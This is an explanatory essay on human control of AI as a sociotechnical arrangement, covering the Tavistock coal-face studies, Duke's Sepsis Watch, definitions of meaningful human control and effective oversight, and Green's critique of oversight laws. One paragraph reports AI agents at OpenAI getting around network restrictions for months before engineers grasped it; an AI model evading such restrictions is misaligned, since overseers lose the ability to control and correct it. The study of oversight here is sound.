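# Human control of AI as a social arrangement: narratives, inequalities and institutions

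## What a sociotechnical system is

A sociotechnical system is a combination of technology, people and the rules that connect them. Researchers study the three together because none of them alone explains the outcome. Banks, hospitals and electricity grids are all examples. People often discuss control of AI as if it were a property of the software, asking whether an engineer can monitor, constrain or switch it off. Anyone who takes the sociotechnical view also has to ask who has the job of watching the software, whether that person has the time and standing to object, and what happens when they do.

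A few terms recur in the debate. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, which turns inputs, such as a patient's blood tests, into outputs, such as a risk score. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Deployment is the stage at which a system comes into contact with people outside research and development. Sociotechnical analysis is most relevant at this stage, according to *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief by Chen and Metcalf that the non-profit research institute Data & Society published in May 2024.

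### The coal-mining study

The concept comes from British coal mines shortly after the Second World War, when the state had just nationalised the industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity failed to rise in step with mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory jobs, absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, and disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved.

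Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. His colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that the men on one seam had organised their work in a new way. (In Chen and Metcalf's version the client is a private mine owner, but Trist describes a nationalised industry.) Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper became the founding text of the field.

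The paper compared two ways of mining coal. Before mechanisation, small self-managing groups were each responsible for the entire cycle of getting coal from a short stretch of face, the exposed wall of coal. The longwall method replaced the short faces with a single very long one. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, the change broke up the social structure of the workers who should have gained from it. Large groups of men now worked the face, each doing one task, and supervisors coordinated them using methods that Trist described as coercive.

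In Bamforth's seam, better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible again. The area general manager devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, proposed how to staff it. They formed groups that swapped roles and shifts with very little supervision. Trist saw high output, few accidents and low absence there, while the conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's usual problems. The men told him they had gone back to practices from before mechanisation and adapted them to the new equipment.

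A later Tavistock study provides better numbers. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised extract from a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in neighbouring pits. Both were in the same seam and had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay account. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as one team, shared one pay account equally, and rotated tasks and shifts by their own scheme.

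| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost to work outside the main cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut, or without losing one | 12 | 65 |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

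The last row is the fairest comparison, since it allows for differences in the coal and for the poorer haulage on the conventional face. The gap is still 17 points, and the researchers traced much of it to how the groups were paid. Managers paid the cuttermen by the yard, so the cuttermen did not much care if they left coal for the next group to dig out. The next group did not object, because it drew extra pay for the extra work. The conventional face lost 32 per cent of its time, and 25 of those 32 points were work that one group had made for another. Nothing was wrong with the machines, but the pay rules gave the groups no reason to care about anything beyond their own tasks.

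Trist and colleagues had compared only one pair of faces, so they claimed the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to beat the worst composite ones. Pay, responsibility and rotation also all differed between the two faces, so the comparison could not separate their effects. Their second comparison helps a little. It covered two composite faces, side by side in one pit, with the same technology and pay agreement. The men on one face mostly kept to a single task, while those on the other moved freely between tasks. The freer team did better, but only by a steady 2 to 3 per cent. Shared pay and shared responsibility therefore seem to have accounted for most of the original gap and rotation for a small part, though this is a rough inference because the measures are not identical.

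These studies led to the principle of joint optimisation, in which the designer chooses the machinery and the organisation of work together, looks for the best match between them, and judges them by their combined results. According to Trist, engineers of the period instead designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and managers then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better terms or friendlier relations, without changing the jobs themselves.

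Joint optimisation also moves control from one set of people to another, which partly explains why it was hard to introduce. On the composite face, the team took over the coordination that officials had done before. Some of the first-line supervisors felt that their jobs had vanished, and one of the three officials above them was no longer needed. Negotiations between management and union had taken a year. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* traces how group autonomy in British mines survived a series of attacks by management, including changed payment systems and new technologies. The miners finally lost it when management imposed full automation, with surveillance that made their work visible from outside.

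### Technologies, people and rules

Sociologists of science later took up the word. In the 1980s, Wiebe Bijker, Trevor Pinch and their collaborators used it to study why machines take the form they do, whereas the Tavistock researchers had mostly asked how to organise work around a given machine. As Chen and Metcalf summarise, Bijker studied early bicycles to find out why only some designs survived, and much of his answer concerned social expectations, especially about gender. Cycling gave women a new freedom to travel. Some designers tried to limit that freedom by both technical and moral means, while others worked to accommodate or restrain young men's daredevil riding.

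Scholars in this tradition use the phrase "social construction" of technology to mean that things like funding priorities, labour conditions and universities both enable and limit what engineers build. The phrase misleads people who take it to mean that engineers can make anything true by agreeing on it. Sheila Jasanoff's "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future that nations unite around, belong to the same tradition.

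Philosophers of technology have defined the term more exactly. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, adopt a 2006 analysis by Peter Kroes and colleagues, who divided a sociotechnical system into technologies, human agents and institutions. "Institution" here means a lasting social rule that enables and constrains what people do, whereas an organisation is a body of people who act under such rules. For example, the National Coal Board was an organisation, while the rule that a cutterman earned by the yard was an institution. Some institutions are formal, like a statute, and others are unwritten habits, such as a junior colleague's reluctance to contradict a senior one. Most grow out of past dealings between people, but people can also design them to some extent, and a new system may need new ones, even if only a manual or an insurance policy.

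Kudina and van de Poel show what difference this makes with the case of a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Engineers can test the algorithm against a fairness metric, but there are several such metrics and they conflict, so choosing one requires knowing the setting. Even a well-chosen metric does not make the system fair, because fairness also depends on factors outside the code. These are whether a civil servant may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether a citizen can bring new evidence or appeal to someone independent.

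Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2020 that AI needs two more building blocks besides the original three, because AI systems can adapt to their surroundings by technical means, whereas older systems adapted only through the people in them. He added "artificial agents", a category broader than AI agents in the current sense, and "technical rules", which regulate how artificial agents interact, much as institutions regulate people. Separating technical rules from institutions is useful because a limit that a programmer writes into an agent and a staff policy on when to overrule that agent fail in different ways, though they may have the same purpose.

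The sociotechnical claim is that an account of the technology alone, or of the people alone, will get the outcome wrong. Chen and Metcalf insist that this differs from the truism that technology and society affect each other, which pictures two separate things that sometimes interact. The sociotechnical claim can also be tested. If the two coal faces had performed alike under their different pay rules, it would have been false of them, whereas the truism would have been consistent with any result.

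### Sepsis Watch

The best-known modern example is Sepsis Watch, a system that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed to find sepsis sooner among emergency department patients. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system worked. The developers trained a model on about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it used a patient's history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to estimate the chance that the patient would meet a definition of sepsis within the next four hours. An application then showed each patient on a card, coloured from yellow for low risk to red for high risk, or black if the patient already met the definition.

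A coloured card led to treatment only if staff acted on it. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, who monitored the emergency department remotely, read the chart of each patient on a red or black card and telephoned the physician in charge, who always made the decision. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse made sure that the staff ordered and completed the standard set of tests and treatments.

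The nurses' telephone calls to physicians were the delicate part. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians and heard that some physicians at first did not know who was calling and worried about malpractice suits if they declined to treat. One physician described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow". One nurse said it would be hard to press doctors for antibiotics if they had never met the nurses and did not really know what the nurses did. So the nurses read the chart before calling and opened with a detail from it, to show that "this is not like, a cold call".

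Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this sort of effort repair work. The new system had disrupted working relationships and unspoken rules at the hospital, and nurses did most of the repair, which often went unseen and undervalued. Chen and Metcalf go further, writing that the designers had not considered how much of the labour would fall to nurses and technicians. That seems too strong. Sandhu and colleagues report that the nurses were the intended main users and received extensive in-person training, and that three of the eight they interviewed had helped to develop the programme. The plan more plausibly left out the diplomacy a nurse needs to persuade a busy stranger of higher rank to take a prediction seriously.

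A more accurate model would probably have reduced the need for this diplomacy but not removed it. Nurses praised the model's accuracy, but physicians trusted it less. They pointed to missed cases and false alarms, and one complained that an order for blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The definition of sepsis may explain this complaint. In the validation study, *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020), a patient counted as septic only if the record contained, among other signs, an order for a blood culture. The model therefore learned to predict, in part, the doctor's own suspicion. A model can score well by that standard and still flag patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. To be useful, the call had to come after the physician had examined the patient but before the physician had thought of sepsis, and that timing depends on the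 department's pace of work. Several physicians thought the same tool would do more good with trainees or in hospitals with fewer resources.

Fifteen volunteers, four of whom had helped to build the programme, can explain how staff came to use or resist Sepsis Watch, but they cannot show that it saved lives. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), credits the system with better adherence to the treatment standard, but the percentages it cites are from before the launch. The acknowledgements in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) are reassuring about the independence of Data & Society's evaluation, since they show that outside foundations paid for it while Duke Health paid for the system. Independence is still a concern because Madeleine Clare Elish also contributed to the developers' own account, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis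 Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020).

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a study of a different sepsis model, offers some support. It reports that deaths fell after the model was introduced. There too, nurses received the alerts first, and they passed on about 55 per cent of them. Patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get antibiotics in time, and the paper suggests that the nurses' filtering was one reason for the improvement. It may have been, but nurses presumably passed on the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated fastest anyway.

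### Is the word too vague to guide anyone?

A regulator or an engineer might accept all of this and still find "sociotechnical" useless, because if everything around a machine counts, it is unclear where to start. Chen and Metcalf concede much of this complaint. They note that official policy documents use the term without defining it and that AI companies apply it to assorted research. They also suspect that some technologists use it to dismiss social difficulties they would rather not take responsibility for. They insist that the word is not a catch-all for everything that is "too hard to do".

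They propose replacing the word with three questions. The first is what systems surround the technology. At Duke, a planner who asked this would have noticed the telephone calls and the differences in rank. The second is what problem the technology can actually solve. Their example is a 2016 US law that required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Vendors promised efficiency and lawmakers wanted less fraud. But much of an aide's work does not divide into discrete tasks, and aides found the app burdensome and felt watched, in some cases criminalised. More precise tracking would not have helped, because the app's designers had misunderstood the work. The third question is what power inequalities are involved. When a company cleans up a model's outputs, for instance,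 it matters who has to read the toxic material first.

These questions narrow the search, but Chen and Metcalf offer them only as starting points. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) describes something closer to a checklist. Herrmann and his colleagues drew 173 items from 17 papers, compared them with 306 recorded problems from 13 cases in health care, manufacturing, education and other fields, and ended with eight rules of thumb. One is that people should be able to see how a task is going and get feedback on whether it succeeded. The physicians at Duke asked for this kind of feedback on the cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, so Herrmann had to revise the rules using published guidelines on AI rather than a comparable set of recorded problems.

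The coal researchers had a stricter way to avoid vagueness. They named the rules they thought mattered, found two coal faces that differed in little besides those rules, and stated beforehand which results would support their claims. Few studies of AI in use come near that standard. Even a study that met it would leave open how to respond to its findings. A hospital that discovers how much its alert system depends on its nurses' tact can give the nurses more time and authority, or it can send the alerts straight to the physicians and check whether they read them.

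## What counts as human control of AI

At Duke, a physician had the final say on every patient that Sepsis Watch flagged, so people controlled the system in one common sense. But the physician could not change the model, the nurse who telephoned could not order treatment, and the decision to use the software had been the hospital's. Guidelines, laws and academic papers use five main terms for arrangements like these: human in the loop, human on the loop, human in command, human oversight and meaningful human control. An arrangement can satisfy one of these and fail another, although writers often treat them as interchangeable.

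### In the loop, on the loop, in command

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command" describe a person's role in relation to a system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, name all three as ways to achieve oversight. *Human oversight*, datacraft's guide for people who build AI, gives short definitions based on the EU's. With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision, so the system's output takes effect only after someone acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and people intervene while designing it and monitoring it in operation. A human in command oversees the system and its wider effects and can decide when and how to use it.

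Sepsis Watch put the physician in the loop. If the software had ordered blood tests by itself and a nurse could have cancelled them, the nurse would have been on the loop. Any manager who could withdraw the software from the emergency department was in command. These three roles seem to concern different decisions. Being in command is about whether to use the system at all, and a hospital can have someone in command with or without someone in the loop. A summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes the three as different degrees of oversight, which seems less accurate because it suggests they are points on one scale.

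None of the three terms specifies what the person can do from that position, so a physician who signs every order without reading it still counts as being in the loop.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign against autonomous weapons took up this problem first. Such weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, called for a ban in 2012. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law oblige states to keep each individual attack under "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" mattered because the British government already held that its weapons would always remain under human control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) replied that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

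The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly among diplomats and scholars. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, scholars had first proposed keeping a person in or on the loop, then concluded that this guaranteed little when the machine worked at a speed and scale far beyond human ability. But people who used the phrase disagreed about what it required. Some held that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought it enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, even if nobody took part at the moment of attack.

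In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory with one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control their own actions when two conditions are met. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons in a broad enough range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic man who stays indoors while someone in the street needs his help fails the first condition, even though he knows he ought to go. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process by which people decide and act, and adapt both conditions accordingly.

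They call the first condition tracking. A decision-making system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. To explain "responsive", they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which turns on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a targeting system reports whether children are present. It tracks their presence if both of these statements are true:

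- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

To be under human control, a weapon has to track both the facts and people's reasons for acting on them, so that its behaviour would change if either changed. A good record does not show that it does. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* later applied the idea of tracking to cars. It treats tracking as a matter of degree and bases control less on a causal link than on how closely the system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons.

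The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet two requirements together:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

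The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car when it crashes but their responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, and neither requires a human in the loop. A self-driving car could be under meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel if it followed the traffic rules set by legislators and someone met the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a separate lane could help by preventing encounters with cyclists that the car cannot handle safely. Conversely, a soldier who confirms every strike by reflex is in the loop, but the system may be under nobody's meaningful control.

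The weak point of tracking is that it leaves open whose reasons count. People can reasonably disagree about whether the relevant reasons are those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. In one of the paper's examples, a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The paper counts this weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. This usefully separates control from good conduct and leaves the commander clearly to blame, but it also means that nearly every working system tracks somebody's reasons. A company that claims to have met the condition therefore tells the public little unless it specifies whose reasons its system tracks and what those reasons are.

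### What an overseer needs

Human oversight is narrower than meaningful human control because it is a job that somebody holds. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. In their view, its main purpose is to reduce risk, and an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

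| Condition | Definition | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation in which they must decide | A warning leaves only a few seconds to understand it |
| Self-control | The person can choose any available course of action and carry it through | The job is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it |
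| Fitting intentions | The person's intentions suit the role | A racist overseer of university admissions marks down applicants of colour |

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may need only a person who can disregard its advice. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and distinguish an unattractive option, which is still real, from a "pseudo-option", which only seems to make a difference. People appear to notice when they lack a real option. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who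 had one.

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, so their account can be confused with meaningful human control. Their conditions apply to the particular person overseeing the system, whereas anyone from the designer to the user can satisfy the tracing condition. Their conditions also require the overseer to actually know enough, while tracing only requires someone to be in a position to understand.

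*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as something an organisation builds, because a single overseer can see only so much. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and two of its contributors, Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, had also worked with Sterz, so it extends the earlier account more than it independently confirms it. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it. The work may be divided among several people and supported by technology.

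The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and procedures that apply to them. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, this layer includes the software, the radiologist who reads its output and the clinical protocol. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing risk, the people who do it, their tools, and the rules and resources they work with, such as the hours set aside for checking. One person can belong to both layers, such as a radiologist who uses the software to reach a diagnosis and also reports that it keeps missing a certain kind of bleed.

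Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. At the real-time level, someone corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist rewrites a faulty AI report on one patient. At the systemic level, people look at many outputs together and change the model, the task or the organisation. A developer might notice that accuracy has slipped over several months and retrain the model. At the compliance level, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The boundary between the last two levels is unclear, because the paper describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring but its own example relies on accumulated reports. The two seem to differ in purpose rather than speed.

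The systemic level matters because some faults are invisible in any single case. If a model refuses loans to one group more often than to another, each refusal may look reasonable to the person who reviews it. The unfairness appears only when someone compares many decisions.

Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by the overseer's capacities, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Results matter more in the end, but they are harder to measure because an evaluator has to estimate what would have gone wrong without the overseer. If a system has never failed, even a well-informed and alert overseer has no results to show. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that existing evaluation methods may not be adequate for this. For now, capacities are easier to check, though checking them gives no assurance that harm will fall.

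### Technical and institutional control

*Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 policy proposal by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, distinguishes technical from institutional control of AI. Technical control concerns whether it is possible to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to stop achieves nothing if nobody can carry it out. But an organisation can have technical control without institutional control, for example when it has a working off switch that nobody is willing or able to use.

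For Rosenbacke and colleagues, people have control only if they can prevent, interrupt or constrain what happens, and must answer for failing to act when they should. The ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a halt does not count, although organisations often present these as control.

They also require intervention to come while it can still change the outcome. If an action is irreversible, control exists only before the point of no return. How quickly people must respond therefore depends on the setting. A bank that discovers after a week that it wrongly refused a loan can often still grant it, but a commander who needs a minute to recall a missile that lands in thirty seconds has no control over it.

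*Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), an abstract posted on the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's Legal Theory Blog, summarises a similar argument. Arthur Sidney calls this institutional condition "meaningful human control", a use of the phrase far from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. He adds that control has to survive changes of system and supplier. He uses "authority drift" to describe practical decisions passing gradually to an AI system or an outside provider without anyone having chosen to give them up.

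### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a bank's model recommends whether to grant each loan, and nothing happens until a reviewer confirms or overrides the recommendation, but the bank cuts her bonus when she takes too long on a case. In the second, a regulator has the legal power to halt an AI system but has never used that power. In the third, an engineer can switch a system off, but nobody tells her when it starts to malfunction.

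| Definition | Loan reviewer | Regulator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Human on the loop | Does not apply, since she acts on every case | Passes only if it monitors the system | Fails, since she is not monitoring |
| Human in command | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Effective oversight (Sterz and colleagues) | Doubtful on intentions and knowledge | Unproven | Fails on knowledge |
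| Effective oversight (Gaube and colleagues) | Doubtful, because intervening costs her too much | Depends on whether harm falls | Fails on information |
| Tracking | Fails, if applicants' circumstances are the relevant reasons | Unproven | Fails |
| Tracing | Depends on the managers | Depends on who else is involved | Can pass |
| Technical control | Passes | Depends on the system | Passes |
| Institutional control | Fails on independence and time | Unproven | Fails on information |

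The loan reviewer has causal power, because her override works. Losing her bonus makes overriding unattractive, but Sterz and colleagues would still count it as a real option. Her difficulty is closer to what they call a role conflict. Their example is a personnel manager whose duty to prevent unfairness clashes with a duty to invite only the best candidates. The reviewer owes applicants a careful reading, but she benefits from working quickly, which also limits what she can learn about each case. Gaube and colleagues reach a similar result because they include the downsides of delay among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible.

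The definitions differ more over what is at fault. Sterz and colleagues partly blame the reviewer's intentions, which suggests better training or a more conscientious reviewer. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame her lack of independence and time, which suggests changing the bonus. The coal-face studies support changing the bonus, since better training would probably not have changed how the cuttermen worked while their pay stayed the same.

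The regulator is the hardest case because it has formal authority, but nobody knows whether its power works. It may never have used that power because no company gave it cause to, or because it was unwilling to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stop power that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

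Despite that example, a power that goes unused may still be effective. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves note that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for each use of the strongest, and they warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A credible threat may also prevent the harm that would have called for a stop, in which case Gaube and colleagues would have to count the oversight as effective. A rehearsal in front of independent observers could show whether an order reaches the right people and whether they can carry it out in time, but not whether the regulator would issue the order against a company that its own government relied on.

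The engineer passes the test of technical control but fails nearly all the others because she lacks information. The exception is tracing, since she may know what the system can do and that people will blame her if it does harm, and tracing does not require her to learn of the malfunction. The reason she did not know also matters. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, she was not responsible for containing a fault she had no means of knowing about. If she had muted the alerts herself, her position would resemble the drunk driver's, and her responsibility would trace back to that choice.

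Telling her might not have been enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant signs must be available, someone must notice them, and someone must interpret them correctly. The invented engineer lacks the first, so an extra alarm would help her. The engineers at OpenAI had the first and at least part of the second, but they needed someone with the time and knowledge to work out what the traffic meant.

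### How users of AI agents talk about control

*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how people discuss control of AI agents in two new Reddit communities. Members of r/openclaw install and run OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents that people host themselves. Members of r/moltbook discuss Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post and vote while humans mostly watch. The study period runs from 1 January to 6 February 2026, but both communities became active only on 30 January, so the data cover about a week of discussion. Shi and DiFranzo grouped 865 posts and 1,868 comments into 698 threads.

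A topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, produced three topics for the combined threads. One analyst gave each topic a theme.

| Theme | r/openclaw | r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Delegating tasks | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability and execution risk | 10.9% | 79.0% |

The two profiles differ by 0.418 on a scale from 0 (identical mixtures) to 1 (no overlap), a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005). Shi and DiFranzo conclude that both communities referred to "human control" but meant different things by it. In r/openclaw it meant limits on what an agent may do, such as permissions, resource limits and ways of undoing mistakes. In r/moltbook it concerned legitimacy, including whether to trust what an agent posts and who is responsible for it. The first meaning is close to technical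 control, and the second is closer to tracing.

The conclusion is plausible, but the figures give it little support. The most typical words of the three topics are mostly ordinary, like "use", "help", "run", "post" and "think". Only "human" and perhaps "check" suggest control, and none suggests unreliability, so the themes depend heavily on one analyst's judgement. The names "openclaw" and "moltbook" are also among the typical words, which would help to separate the communities whatever their members thought about control. A second method of grouping the threads gave a similar gap between the communities, but that too may show only that they discuss different products. Shi and DiFranzo's own reading also does not fit well with the table, which puts most r/moltbook threads under reliability rather than trust or legitimacy.

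Their practical advice does not depend on the statistics. Readers of an agent's posts need to know where the posts came from. The people who run the agent need permissions and a way to reverse its actions, because a label identifying it as an AI does not stop it from deleting their files.

### Can tracing spread responsibility too thinly?

Philosophers devised the tracing condition to prevent gaps in responsibility, but it could help create them. The condition is met if there is a responsible person at any point in the chain from designer to user, and for AI systems that chain is often long. A programmer can point to the company that bought the system, the company to its operator, and the operator back to the programmer. Since any one of them would satisfy the condition, each may assume that another has taken responsibility.

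Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that one person must have both kinds of understanding, so an organisation cannot meet the condition by combining what different people know. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect the commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Together, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, and nobody intends misuse, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control because no single person has both kinds.

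They also give people along the chain duties to one another. A pilot must check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers must make that check reasonably easy. If he made the check and the systems still failed him, responsibility moves back up the chain to whoever neglected their duty. Sharing responsibility does not have to dilute it. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer and the organisation deploying the system are both responsible for a risk if both have causal power, knowledge and self-control with regard to it.

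This answers the objection logically, but people may still leave a problem to each other even when each meets the condition. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Both could have understood the system and expected blame, so tracing would not have revealed the problem. They recommended clearer roles. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want an identifiable person, rather than a committee or a job title, to own each consequential decision, with a record of who supplied the evidence and who objected. They want to prevent committees from obscuring who is responsible for a decision, without making one person answer for a whole institution's failure. Sidney would let several bodies share authority, provided that the path from evidence to decision to enforceable action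 can be traced.

These proposals also add something that the tracing condition lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing ensures someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, but the condition as they state it requires only understanding. The bank could meet it with an analyst who knows the lending model's faults and expects to take the blame for them but has no authority to withdraw the model. The manager who set the penalty for slow cases would be a better choice. She can find out how many errors the reviewers let through, applicants could fairly blame her for them, and she can change the penalty.

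## How well one person can oversee an AI system

If the bank stopped cutting the loan reviewer's bonus for slow work, she would have the authority, time and independence to overrule the lending model, but she would still have to work out which of its recommendations were wrong. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people usually cannot do this, and that laws based on the assumption that they can are harmful. Most lawmakers who call for human oversight make that assumption.

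### Green's argument

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment when an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. His argument has three steps:

1. Policymakers in many countries let governments use algorithms for important decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do the overseeing that these policies require.
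3. The policies therefore leave the harms in place, make flawed algorithms look safe to adopt, and move the blame for failures from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

Green read 41 documents to establish the premise about policy. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the phrase each relied on.

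| Approach | Documents | What it requires | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Someone takes part in the decision, or the affected person gets certain protections, often a right to human review afterwards | A token human is enough to escape the rule, and many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Staff may override the algorithm | Staff tend to override it in the wrong cases |
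| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Staff can disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information | Explanations rarely help, and over-reliance survives training |

The classification seems fair. But Green found the documents by searching for recent laws and following up news stories and academic papers, and he chose to include tools that were already controversial. His counts therefore do not measure how common each approach is worldwide. This does not weaken the argument, which requires only that important laws depend on oversight. One such law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

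The premise about human ability is more contentious. Green cites a study in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores in harmful ways, typically by detaining defendants recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green's claim covers both cases because he holds that people are bad at telling which outputs to reject, however much they trust the machine overall.

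Green reviews studies without pooling their results, so his statement that the "vast majority" of research supports him is his own reading of it. One study he cites points the other way. It found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The evidence therefore better supports calling people unreliable at oversight than unable to do it. Green mostly words his claim that way, and he says that how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question.

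A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Gaube and colleagues cite it among the evidence that overseers can fail. They call outperforming the better of the two "synergy" and rank it above two easier goals, taking over when a system fails and detecting its individual errors. A pair that does worse than its better member can still make fewer mistakes than the AI alone if the person was the better one, but if the AI was better, the person made the results worse.

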